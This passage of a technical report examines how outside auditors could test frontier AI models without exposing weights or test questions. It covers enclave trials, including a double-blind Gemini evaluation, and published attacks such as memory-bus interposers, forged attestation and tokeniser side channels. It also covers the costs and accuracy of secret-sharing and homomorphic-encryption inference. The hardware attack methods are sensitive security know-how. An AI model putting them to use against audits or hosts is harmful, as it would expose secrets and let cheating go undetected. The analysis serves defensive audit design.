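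The prototype also relies on Amazon to run the cloud and to vouch for the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makes of enclave, so that each reader can decide which one to trust. The result would be harder to fake, but a flaw in any one of them could leak the weights and the questions.

### Pour Demain's trial: activations from a very large model

Neither of these trials involved looking inside the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) had argued that auditors need to do so, and in 2026 Tlaie tried it in an enclave for Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. The model, GLM-5.1, has about 744 billion parameters and ran on eight H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the trial in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, written on behalf of Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave service.

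Pour Demain's design would let an auditor record activations and alter them to steer the model's behaviour. The auditor could also calculate gradients with respect to the input and see which "experts" (sub-networks that each handle part of the text) the model uses. Further controls restrict and monitor what leaves the enclave. Tlaie used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK institute, for the work on activations.

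Because GLM-5.1's weights are public, the trial tested whether such an audit is practical but put no developer's secrets at risk. A developer with secret weights might object to the hardware, because the H200 belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, whose GPUs send each other partial results unencrypted.

McCann-Sayles and Verma report that confidential mode increased running time by 33% to 38% when vllm-lens was attached. Based on their table, the increase appears to have been 33.4% for GLM-5.1 and 38.3% for another model, which they do not name. Ordinary inference with GLM-5.1 took only 6.7% longer in confidential mode.

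The difference comes from the way vllm-lens collects activations. Confidential mode delays every command that the CPU sends to the GPU, and inference software normally avoids most of this delay by replaying a recorded sequence of commands. But vllm-lens copies out the activations using hooks, small pieces of Python code that run with each layer. A replay happens entirely on the GPU and doesn't run the Python code, so vllm-lens has to turn replay off. The CPU then sends each command separately, and every one is delayed.

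McCann-Sayles and Verma checked this explanation by switching off the recordings without attaching vllm-lens. On the unnamed model, confidential mode added 33.1%, nearly as much as with vllm-lens attached, so the hooks themselves account for a few percentage points at most.

Their timings also show that the enclave added less delay than vllm-lens did. Outside the enclave, a run of the unnamed model took 0.445 seconds with recordings and 1.567 seconds with vllm-lens, about 3.5 times as long. Inside the enclave, the run with vllm-lens took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times the 0.445 seconds for plain inference.

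A better tool could switch off the recordings only for the layers that the auditor wants to read. Nobody had built one when McCann-Sayles and Verma wrote, but it would suit an auditor looking for lies, since Goyal, Cen and Ho found that one layer near the output carried most of the useful signal. Even the existing tool is affordable for a few hundred questions, because eight H200 GPUs rent for roughly $35 an hour. The delay therefore matters much less than it would in a commercial service.

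The Tinfoil account reports the speed of the audit but no findings about GLM-5.1's behaviour. It is good evidence that existing interpretability software works in an enclave on a model of this size, but it gives no evidence on whether the activations revealed anything that GLM-5.1's replies did not.

### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial in which both sides had something real to protect. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, gives the details.

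AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The companies that wrote them had signed non-disclosure agreements, and even most members of the MLCommons working groups had not seen the prompts. Singapore's institute brought its own private prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

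The test ran on Google's cloud, in an Intel TDX enclave with one H100, and PySyft again managed the submissions and approvals. According to OpenMined, neither auditor could see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies. AVERI received the encrypted replies, decrypted them and had its own staff judge them, so it did not have to rely on a total alone.

Google's announcement says the company can "cryptographically verify" that each side's material stays private. The technical report makes a weaker claim, because AVERI had agreed to leave some proprietary code unchecked, outsiders could not reproduce the operating system's builds, and Google itself verified the attestation report.

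Together, these gaps mean that a dishonest Google could in principle have deceived AVERI without the chip manufacturer's help, either through the uninspected code or through a false verification. Nothing suggests that it did. The set-up still protects well against the more ordinary danger that Trask and colleagues emphasise, that test prompts accidentally end up in a company's logs and later in its training data. It offers much less protection against a company determined to cheat.

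The technical report contains no scores. Comparing Gemini's results on the unused prompts with its results on AILuminate prompts it might have been exposed to before would have shown whether keeping prompts secret changes the outcome of a test. Without the scores, the trial is evidence that such a test can be run, but it provides no information about contamination or Gemini's safety.

It contains no measurement of speed either. The figure of "less than 5%" overhead comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, which the 2024 pilot also cited. That figure is plausible but far from certain, because Biderman and colleagues measured a far greater loss of speed on an H100 for a small model than for a large one, and Google has not published the size of Flash Lite.

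This was also not Google's best model. Flash Lite is a line of small, cheap models, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) shows that two later versions, 3.1 and 3.5, already existed in July. Google did put a commercial product at risk, which no developer had done in the earlier trials, but losing an older, smaller model would have harmed it much less than losing its strongest.

### Depth and secrecy, but not together

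| Trial | Model | What the auditor received | Real secrets in the enclave | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute | GPT-2 | Results of approved code | None | H100 |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Overall scores | None | Ordinary processor |
| Pour Demain | GLM-5.1 (744 billion) | Activations | None reported | 8 H200s |
| Google, AVERI and Singapore's institute | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Replies | Weights, some code and prompts | 1 H100 |

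None of these trials gave an auditor white-box access to a developer's strongest model. Pour Demain's trial came closest in access and model size, but it used a model whose weights were already public. The Gemini trial protected real secrets, but the auditors saw only what a user of the model would see.

Combining the two takes more than running both set-ups on one machine. A hook has to attach to a particular layer, so an auditor needs to know something about the architecture, which the developer may want to hide. The tool must also work with the developer's software. GLM-5.1 ran on vLLM, an open-source program for which the UK institute had written vllm-lens, whereas Gemini ran on Google's own code, parts of which AVERI could not read. Activations can also reveal information about the weights, so a developer will want stricter limits on activations leaving the enclave than on replies.

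Some of these problems may have technical solutions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* suggested NNsight, an interpretability tool, as a way for researchers to propose computations on a model without seeing all of its structure. The Google trial's technical report lists similar software as part of the next step, along with clusters of H100 or B200 GPUs for models too large for one machine. The 2024 pilot had already identified a new risk of leaks from such clusters, since the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal how a model works.

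For the biology audit, the institute has one precedent for asking a commercial model secret questions and another for reading the activations of a very large model. It would still be the first to do both with a model whose developer has a lot to lose.

### Are people now the bottleneck?

According to Trask and colleagues, the human work of legal agreements and code review has replaced the slowdown from the hardware as the main obstacle to double-blind tests. The claim about the slowdown is well supported, since even in the slowest GPU trial, a test of a few hundred questions took little machine time.

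There is little evidence for the second half. In the 2024 pilot, computation took only about 4% of the 28 minutes, but the model was tiny and the files were public. The organisers had also planned to assess how long each organisation took to get internal approvals, but the only duration they published was the length of the call. The technical report on the Gemini trial does not list the hours spent by lawyers, engineers or reviewers.

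NCC Group (2025), a security company, reviewed another Google system, Private AI Compute, which runs AI models for phone apps on protected servers. Ten consultants spent a total of 100 person-days on the review between April and September, including 15 on the public report. The review did not cover the underlying platform built on AMD's SEV-SNP, so a complete one would have taken longer. An auditor given 20 business days for its tests could not begin with a review of this size.

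Skipping the review would be reckless. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) found 28 issues in a comparable system, eight of them severe enough that an attacker could have bypassed the privacy protections. But auditors can share much of the work. Once a competent reviewer has checked a general-purpose enclave program, the reviewer for the next audit needs to examine only what has changed.

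Privacy technology can also reduce legal work. Beers and Toner describe an earlier OpenMined project in which outside researchers studied the recommendations of Dailymotion, a French video platform. Dailymotion kept its data on its own server, read the researchers' code and let it run there. Because the researchers never saw the data, the two sides avoided a lengthy legal review. This case was easier than the Gemini trial because the researchers had no secrets of their own and did not need an enclave.

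The claim also leaves out the engineering work. If Google had replaced Gemini's proprietary operations, software could have checked the hidden passages automatically, leaving people less to review or take on trust. Human work is probably the largest burden at present, but some of it is needed because the technical work is unfinished.

NIST, the US standards agency, has announced an agreement for its AI testing centre, CAISI, and OpenMined to research evaluations that keep data, models and benchmarks confidential. The research will use PySyft and its successors.

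## How enclave protection can fail

An enclave can protect the biology audit only if four assumptions hold. The secret in the chip must not leak, the chip's manufacturer must be honest, the attested software must have no serious flaw, and nobody can have tampered with the machine. By the end of 2026, researchers had shown in laboratories how each of these assumptions can fail except the manufacturer's honesty, which outsiders have little means of testing.

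### Flaws in the attested software

In 2025, Google and Intel reviewed the firmware that keeps virtual machines apart under Intel TDX. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports one flaw that would have let a malicious hypervisor take over a protected machine completely, and four that leaked the firmware's own memory. The flaws were in the latest production release, so an institute that carried out every recommended check would not have detected them. Intel has since fixed all five, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers.

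That version of the firmware had gained almost 35,000 lines of code, partly to let a running virtual machine move between servers. A short audit hardly needs this feature, but the extra code is still part of the audit's trusted computing base.

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that became public in November 2026. With Mior, someone who controls a server's hypervisor and start-up firmware can read and change an enclave's memory, or give a malicious enclave the attestation report of a harmless one. The memory attack worked in all 1,000 attempts on a current AMD server chip. *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own summary, calls the attack "software-only", although it needs a device such as a graphics card, which an AI server already has. Skyfall recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine.

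AMD's fixes for the chip's own firmware and microcode date from August, but the company planned to give server makers the remaining updates only in November and December. An institute can refuse to use a machine with old firmware, but that doesn't protect questions it sent before anyone knew of the flaw.

Some inputs also go unmeasured. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses enclaves, gives the example of tables that the host passes to a virtual machine to describe its hardware. These tables can contain code that the machine's operating system runs. According to the essay, Google's cloud publishes no signed reference values for customers to check the tables against. This gap matters most in an audit like the Gemini pilot, where the cloud company also owns the model.

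### Trust in the manufacturer

The manufacturers create and certify the signing keys, so they could forge an attestation report without using a chip. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers this the hardest part of the hardware to accept. *Physical integrity* suggests that Intel and AMD keep the root key material, which a government could order them to hand over, but describes this as speculative.

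Open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra would let outsiders inspect the design of the circuits that handle keys, but not confirm that a factory followed it. For an ordinary commercial audit, the manufacturer's honesty is probably the easiest assumption to accept. Intel would gain little by helping a developer cheat on a biology evaluation and could lose many customers if anyone found out.

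### Cheap attacks on the memory

A server's processor and main memory are separate parts, and someone standing at the machine can reach the connection between them. Enclaves encrypt the data that crosses this connection, but to cover servers' large memories, the manufacturers gave up some protections that earlier enclaves on personal computers had. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the encryption is now deterministic, which means that the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. The processor also cannot tell whether the data it reads back are current or old.

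In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks that exploit these weaknesses with an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and the memory. A fourth attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026.

| Attack | What it broke | Processors | Equipment cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WireTap | Extracted a signing key and forged attestation reports for Intel SGX | Third-generation Intel Xeon, with older DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 |
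| Battering RAM | Defeated the memory protection of Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | Extracted attestation keys and forged reports for Intel SGX and TDX; extracted a signing key from an AMD enclave | Intel Xeon from the fourth generation to Xeon 6, and AMD Zen 5, with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | Read protected memory and forged reports on Intel TDX; tampered with AMD SEV-SNP enclaves | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | $159 in parts |

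The low prices matter most to an auditor. Chuang and colleagues report that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, which would have limited it to well-funded laboratories. The DDRop figure leaves out research and assembly, but De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, have published their board designs and firmware, so anyone repeating the attack can skip most of the research. TDX has an optional stronger mode that limits what DDRop can do to other people's enclaves, but an attacker can still forge the report of their own enclave.

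Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a microcode update could not repair the memory encryption. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix because such attacks are out of scope. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The manufacturers are technically right, since their documents exclude such attacks, but Schneier is right about what most customers think they are buying, which is protection from whoever runs the machine.

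No published attack in this group directly broke NVIDIA's confidential GPU mode. TEE.fail instead passed NVIDIA's attestation by combining a forged Intel report with a genuine GPU report from a different computer, while the workload ran without protection. Forough and colleagues point out that the GPU's protection depends on a trusted Intel or AMD processor beside it.

*GPUBreach* (2026) used induced memory errors to take control of an NVIDIA GPU and then of the computer it was in. It demonstrated the full attack on only one GPU, which was not in confidential mode. The lack of a direct break is only mildly reassuring, because the secrecy and complexity that Gu and colleagues ran into make flaws harder to find.

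### Who hosts the machine

Physical access is a greater risk in an audit than for most cloud customers, because one of the two parties may own the server. If the developer hosts the biology audit, it could extract a signing key and forge a report for an enclave that doesn't exist. The institute would then encrypt its questions with a key that the developer holds. The developer could also run a different model and return any score it liked.

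If the institute hosts the audit, the same equipment could expose the weights. This would be worse than leaking the questions, because the institute can write new ones at some expense, but the developer can't make a stolen model secret again. The parts cost $159, so the price won't deter attackers.

The obvious choice for a neutral host is a cloud company that rents out machines. *Physical integrity* describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance, so an attack there would need help from several insiders. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI models themselves, so their neutrality is doubtful when the audit covers their own model or a rival's. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention rogue technicians, parts altered in transit and government-compelled access, and using a neutral host does little to prevent the last of these.

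**A sealed room.** The two sides could inspect a server together, then lock it in a room with cameras and tamper-evident seals. DDRop takes minutes to install and then runs entirely through software, so they would have to inspect the server before sealing it, and the seals would have to stay intact until the machine had erased everything. If the seals were broken, the institute could reject the score, but it couldn't undo any leak of its questions. Seals also don't protect against Mior, which needs nothing attached to the memory.

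Attestation shows that a chip is genuine, but not where it is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that someone could run Google's published firmware on a TDX server in a basement and get a report that looks just like one from Google's data centre. Intel has designed a way for a host to sign a statement that it controls a particular chip, but when the essay appeared, Intel's tools for this had not shipped and AMD had announced no equivalent. Proof of Cloud sends human witnesses to verify individual machines, which is too slow for a whole cloud.

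An audit needs only one or a few machines, so this slow method may suit audits better than other uses. Staff from both sides could record the chips' identities in person and release secrets only to chips on that list. Chuang and colleagues recommend this kind of list.

The connection to the listed machine also needs protection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the usual encryption of internet traffic. A client could verify a legitimate server and still send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Checking the machine's location also does not help if the attacker owns that location.

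Repeating the test on enclaves from several manufacturers, as Schnabl and colleagues suggested, protects the score but gives a thief more machines to attack. The secrets become safer only if each is split so that no single machine holds all of it, as in secure multi-party computation.

None of these remedies is enough alone. The best arrangement available for the biology audit seems to be a rented machine at a company with no stake in the result, with staff from both sides recording the chip's identity.

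### Side channels

A host can sometimes learn what an enclave is doing without reading its memory. Before a model processes a question, software called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens and looks each one up in a table. The table is encrypted, but the host can observe which parts of it the enclave accesses. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) recovered users' prompts on Intel TDX from a single record of these accesses. *OTRO* (2026) reports that the recovered prompts were over 90% similar to the originals.

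For the institute, this is a more pressing danger than an interposer, since a developer that controls the hypervisor could read the questions without opening the server. *TDXRay* (2026) reports Intel's response that careful programming inside the enclave can prevent the leak. *OTRO* proposes one such defence, a tokeniser whose pattern of memory accesses doesn't depend on the text. *TDXRay* also reports that AMD classes the techniques as known and out of scope for its own enclaves.

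So whoever writes the audit software is responsible for this, and the institute should ask specifically about the tokeniser. Relying on the manufacturer's defences can backfire. *TDXploit* found that Intel's protection against one technique for tracing an enclave step by step had a flaw that let attackers trace the enclave more accurately than before.

### Designs that shield only part of a model

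Some designs run only a small part of the work in an enclave and leave the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary GPU. They are meant to let a developer put a secret model on a customer's device, but an auditor with older hardware might be offered the same kind of design.

In one common version, the developer shuffles the weights into a secret order, which the enclave stores. The enclave hides a vector of activations *a* from the GPU by adding random noise *m*. The GPU multiplies the sum by a weight matrix *W* and returns (*a* + *m*)*W*. The enclave then subtracts *mW* to get *aW*.

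The trouble is that calculating *mW* for fresh noise takes as much work as calculating *aW*, so the enclave would save nothing. Designers therefore prepare a small set of *K* noise vectors in advance, along with their products, and mix them in new proportions each time:

*m* = *α*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>1</sub> + … + *α*<sub>*K*</sub>*m*<sub>*K*</sub>

The noise always stays within the *K*-dimensional space that these vectors span, whatever proportions the enclave chooses. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that someone who watches enough exchanges can work out that space, remove the noise and recover the secret order of the weights. The attack took about 6 minutes for one layer of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and it scaled to models with 405 billion. A related attack defeated the hidden test calculations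 that some enclaves use to catch a GPU that returns false results.

The attack works even if the enclave itself functions perfectly, so better chips would not stop it. Using fresh noise would stop it, but would sacrifice the speed that made the design attractive. Now that a confidential GPU can run a whole model with a performance loss of a few percent, there is little reason to accept partial shielding in an audit.

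### Commercial audits and hostile states

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes a modest defence of enclaves by Dionna Glaze, who worked on them at Google before moving to Apple. Glaze thinks it is a mistake to expect an enclave to remove the need to trust the host, because "No security layer has ever been bulletproof." In Glaze's view, an enclave is meant to make handing over customers' data too expensive, and a cloud company that ordered its staff to steal the data could lose its whole business if any of them talked.

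That is a good argument for commercial audits. Auditors today usually rely on a developer's promise not to keep their questions, which a careless log file can break. With an enclave, breaking that promise would take a deliberate crime with accomplices. An enclave also adds little risk for a developer whose weights are already in the same cloud company's data centre.

The argument fails between hostile states. Gloria Z considers using enclaves to verify a treaty on AI. The state under inspection would have the chips in its own buildings, possibly for months before an inspection, and might have influence over a manufacturer. It would have less to fear from whistleblowers or lost customers than a company would. It could also run a second, unmonitored enclave on the same machine, which the first one's attestation would not reveal. Gloria Z calls present enclaves "unacceptably vulnerable" for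 this use but thinks most of the problems can be fixed with years of testing and more open hardware.

The two cases can overlap. An audit of a leading model may be a commercial arrangement between two friendly organisations, but a hostile state would still want to steal the weights. Glaze's argument covers the host's temptation to cheat, but not the risk that a technician in the data centre works for someone else.

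## Computing on secret-shared or encrypted models and data

An attacker who breaks into an enclave can read everything inside it. Secure multi-party computation avoids this by splitting the secrets among several parties, who compute a result together without showing one another their inputs. With homomorphic encryption, one party does all the computing on data that stay encrypted. Neither method depends on a chip manufacturer's honesty or on guards at a data centre. But both are far slower than an enclave, and most systems using either method change the model slightly to make it fit the mathematics.

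### One multiplication on secret shares

Additive secret sharing splits a number into random-looking parts that add up to it. Suppose the developer and the institute work modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. To share the weight 7, the developer picks a random number, say 48, sends it to the institute and keeps 60 (60 + 48 = 108, which leaves 7). The institute could have received 48 whatever the weight was, so it learns nothing about the weight from its share. The institute shares its input, 5, in the same way, sending 90 to the developer and keeping 16.

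Each side can add its shares of the weight and the input without communicating with the other. The developer's two shares add up to 150, which is 49 modulo 101, and the institute's add up to 64. The sum of these results is 113, which is 12 modulo 101, the same as 7 + 5.

Multiplication is harder, because (60 + 48) × (90 + 16) contains products of one party's share and the other's, such as 60 × 16. The usual solution is a multiplication triple, three helper values *a*, *b* and *c* = *ab* that the parties hold as shares before the computation starts. Here *a* = 20 and *b* = 30, so *c* = 600, or 95 modulo 101.

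The parties now open two differences, which means that they publish their shares of them and add these up. The differences are *d* = 7 − 20 = −13 and *e* = 5 − 30 = −25. The product they want is then

7 × 5 = (*d* + *a*)(*e* + *b*) = *de* + *db* + *ea* + *c*

Both sides know *d* and *e*, so each can compute its share of the right-hand side from its own shares of *a*, *b* and *c*. One side, here the developer, also adds *de*.

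| | Developer | Institute | Total modulo 101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 60 | 48 | 7 |
| Input | 90 | 16 | 5 |
| *a* | 33 | 88 | 20 |
| *b* | 71 | 60 | 30 |
| *c* | 40 | 55 | 95 |
| Weight − *a* (opened) | 27 | 61 | 88, the same as −13 |
| Input − *b* (opened) | 19 | 57 | 76, the same as −25 |
| Product | 31 | 4 | 35 |

The opened values reveal nothing as long as the helper values are random and used only once. If the parties used *a* = 20 again for a second weight of 9, they would open −11, and the institute would learn that the two weights differ by 2. Reusing noise also broke the partly shielded enclave designs.

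The two parties can produce the triples themselves with slower cryptography, or a third party, called a dealer, can produce and distribute them.

### From one product to a layer

A layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and adds up the products. A square weight matrix in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 4,096 rows and columns, so applying it to one token takes almost 17 million multiplications. None of these products depends on another, so the parties can use a triple made of whole matrices and open all the differences at once instead of making a separate exchange for each product. The additions need no messages.

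The functions between the matrix multiplications cause more trouble. Softmax turns a list of scores *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*n*</sub> into proportions that add up to 1:

softmax(*s*)<sub>*i*</sub> = e<sup>*s*<sub>*i*</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*s*<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>*s*<sub>*n*</sub></sup>)

GELU multiplies each number by a factor that is close to 0 for very negative numbers and close to 1 for large positive ones. Neither function is a sum of products. A party can't tell from its share whether the hidden number is positive, so the parties may have to convert the number into shared binary digits and compare those, and each step can't start until the previous one finishes.

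*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that run transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, on hidden data. On an ordinary computer, matrix multiplications take most of the time. According to the review, multi-party computation shifts the main burden to softmax and GELU, which need many exchanges of messages. Matrix multiplications need only one, though the volume of data still grows with the model.

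The number of exchanges matters most when the parties are far apart. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, tested their system with round-trip delays of 0.5 and 80 milliseconds. Excluding computation time, a thousand consecutive exchanges would take half a second at the shorter delay and 80 seconds at the longer one.

### Keeping the questions encrypted

Homomorphic encryption removes the back-and-forth. The institute encrypts its question and sends it to the developer, whose server runs the model without decrypting the question or any intermediate value. The server returns an encrypted result that only the institute's key can open. The weights are unencrypted but stay on the developer's server.

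This suits an audit well, with a few reservations. The institute still learns the architecture, which *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding et al., 2026) assumes both sides know. In Themis, the system described in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen et al., 2026), the user also converts the query's tokens into embeddings before encrypting them. The institute would therefore need a copy of the embedding table, which is part of the weights. The Themis paper treats all the weights as public, but a developer might object to sharing the table.

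Every ciphertext (a piece of encrypted data) contains a small random error that makes the encryption secure. Calculations enlarge this error, and multiplication enlarges it much faster than addition does. In CKKS, the scheme these systems mainly use, the server controls the error by rescaling a ciphertext after each multiplication, which uses up one of a limited number of levels. The number of levels a calculation needs depends on its depth, the number of multiplications in a row. For example, computing *x*<sup>8</sup> as ((*x*<sup>2</sup>)<sup>2</sup>)<sup>2</sup> takes three levels. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) allows 13. When a ciphertext has no levels left, the server must refresh it before multiplying it again.

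Refreshing, or bootstrapping, restores the levels without decrypting anything. It is a long calculation on encrypted data, 15 multiplications deep in Cachemir, and it adds a little error. On a GPU, Cachemir took 3.02 seconds for each of Llama 3's 32 layers, including 1.78 seconds for refreshing.

Softmax uses up levels quickly because it ends in a division, which CKKS can only approximate by repeated multiplication. ROSETTA switches to a second encryption scheme for the division and looks up the answer in an encrypted table. A table lookup handles one number at a time, so it would be slow for the thousand or so exponentials, but softmax divides by only one total. On an ordinary processor, this cut the time for a softmax over 1,024 scores from 149 seconds to 31.

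The bottleneck can be either non-linear functions or matrix multiplications. Yu, Ding and colleagues attribute over 70% of the time to non-linear functions when a model generates one token at a time. But when Fan and colleagues processed a 128-token input with an older method, matrix multiplications took 76% of the time, largely because the server repeatedly converted the weights into a form it could multiply with ciphertexts. Reusing the converted weights, along with other changes, made the whole run 4.5 times as fast.

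### What each token costs

The largest model in the papers that Das and colleagues reviewed grew quickly at first, from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023, when *PUMA* announced "Secure Inference of LLaMA-7B in Five Minutes". SIGMA reached 13 billion in 2024, and no conventional system has run a larger model of the ordinary kind since. A later system ran a 70-billion-parameter model but encrypted only part of it.

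The table lists results from 2025 and 2026. Some figures are second-hand, including one for Priveri, a multi-party system that Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) describe in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*. "Honest-but-curious" means a party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A dash means the named source gives no figure.

| System | Model | Sequence length (tokens) | Time per token | Data sent | Hardware | Threat model |
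| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Cachemir* | Llama 3, 8 billion | 512 | 1.6 minutes | Encrypted input and output only | 1 A100 GPU | Two honest-but-curious parties |
| *ROSETTA* | Llama 3, 8 billion | 512 to about 8,000 | 5.2 to 6.8 minutes | Encrypted input and output only | 1 A100 | Two honest-but-curious parties |
| Themis, by Fan and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion | 128 | 6.1 minutes for the whole input | Encrypted input and output only | 1 H100 | Honest-but-curious server; weights public |
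| Park and colleagues, cited by Fan and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | 4,096, with the last 128 encrypted | 85 seconds for the whole input | – | 8 RTX 4090s | – |
| NEXUS, cited by Das and colleagues | 8 billion | – | 52 seconds in batches of 32; about 28 minutes alone | – | 4 A100s | Two honest-but-curious parties |
| BumbleBee, cited by Das and colleagues | 7 billion | – | 14 minutes | 5.6 GB per token | Ordinary processors | Two honest-but-curious parties |
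| Priveri, cited by Scaramuzza and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | – | 22 seconds | – | – | Parties that do not collude, with random checks |

This is not a ranking, since Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 possible pairs among their 62 systems and found only one pair whose published results allow a direct comparison. Even measurements of the same system can differ widely. Cachemir reports 1.61 minutes per token, but ROSETTA, which shares three authors with Cachemir, rebuilt that system in its own software and reports 8.16 minutes on the same type of GPU. Both papers add up the times of separate parts instead of timing a complete run. The slower figure seems safer for planning.

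The computing time for the biology audit depends mostly on the form of the questions. If the institute asks 300 multiple-choice questions, each answer needs only one token, and the whole test would take about 30 hours on one H100 at Themis's speed, which is practical. If it wants written replies of 300 tokens each, ROSETTA would need about 26 hours per reply and most of a year for the whole test, though the developer could divide the work among many GPUs. Batching also helps, because an auditor with hundreds of questions can easily fill a batch of 32. NEXUS's lower figure is therefore reasonable for an audit, though not for someone waiting for a single answer.

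All of this applies to models with about 8 billion parameters, but the institute wants to test a leading model. Das and colleagues projected the overhead for larger models. At 70 billion parameters, one token would take between two minutes and several hours, compared with tens of milliseconds without protection. The low end of that range comes from SIGMA and leaves out the dealer's preparation, which would produce about 1.4 terabytes of key material for each run. Sending that over a fast local network would take some 20 minutes, much longer than the computation itself. At 405 billion parameters, BumbleBee's method would need about 13 hours per token. These are extrapolations well beyond anything measured, but they would have to be too high by a factor of a thousand or more for the time to approach that of ordinary inference, to which an enclave adds a few percent.

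### Is the altered model still the model under audit?

The accuracy loss, the difference that protection makes to the reported result, has two main sources. One is rounding. Secret sharing works with whole numbers, but weights and activations are fractions, so systems store each number in fixed-point form, with a set number of digits after the point. With two decimal digits, 0.37 × 1.24 becomes 37 × 124 = 4,588, which stands for 0.4588. The parties then drop the last two digits to return to the agreed format, which leaves 0.45. Real systems keep many more digits, but they round after every multiplication.

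Dropping digits is awkward when no party can see the whole number. One method takes less computation but sometimes gets the last digit wrong. Other researchers had shown that this method is also insecure, so Lycklama and colleagues used an exact one.

The second source is usually more serious. CKKS can only add and multiply, so designers replace functions such as e<sup>*x*</sup> with polynomials, which use only those two operations. A polynomial matches the original function only over a limited range. For example, 1 + *x* + *x*<sup>2</sup>/2 + *x*<sup>3</sup>/6 stays within 0.06 of e<sup>*x*</sup> when *x* is between −1 and 1. At *x* = −5 it gives about −12, while the true value is 0.007.

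Designers therefore must know in advance how large the numbers inside the model will get. Fan and colleagues measured them on ordinary text and widened the ranges by a factor of 1.2, but they acknowledge this doesn't guarantee every input will fit. This matters for auditors because they often write strange inputs on purpose, and a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards may also push its internal values outside the measured range. When Yu, Ding and colleagues ran Llama 3 with the substitutes from two earlier systems, NEXUS and MOAI, the errors grew out of control.

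Better substitutes reduce performance on standard tests only slightly. Most of the results below are in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, so higher is worse.

| Source | Model | Test | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Cachemir* | Llama 3, 8 billion | Accuracy in judging whether two sentences mean the same | 71.32% to 71.57% |
| *Cachemir* | Llama 3, 8 billion | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | None (8.83) |
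| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 12.67 to 12.79 |
| *ROSETTA* | Llama 3, 8 billion | Perplexity, average of five datasets | +1.6% |
| *ROSETTA* | Qwen2, 7 billion | Same | +0.1% |
| *ROSETTA* | Mistral, 7 billion | Same | +0.6% |
| *ROSETTA* | DeepSeek, 8 billion | Same | +3.3% |

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Fan and colleagues used only eight short samples and ran the substitutes without encryption. Their paper has the placeholder "XXX" where the result for the encrypted model belongs. ROSETTA also tested Cachemir's substitutes and found that perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 2.0%, whereas the Cachemir paper reports no change. A method that looks reasonable can still fail. PEGASUS, an older system that uses one small lookup table for each function, raised perplexity by 10% on Mistral and by 266% on Qwen2.

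None of these tests measures safety. Perplexity averages over many tokens, but whether a model refuses can depend on a single one. If "I" and "Sure" are almost equally likely as the first word of a reply, a tiny error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply will follow from that word. An altered model could therefore have nearly the same perplexity as the original and still answer a few dangerous questions differently.

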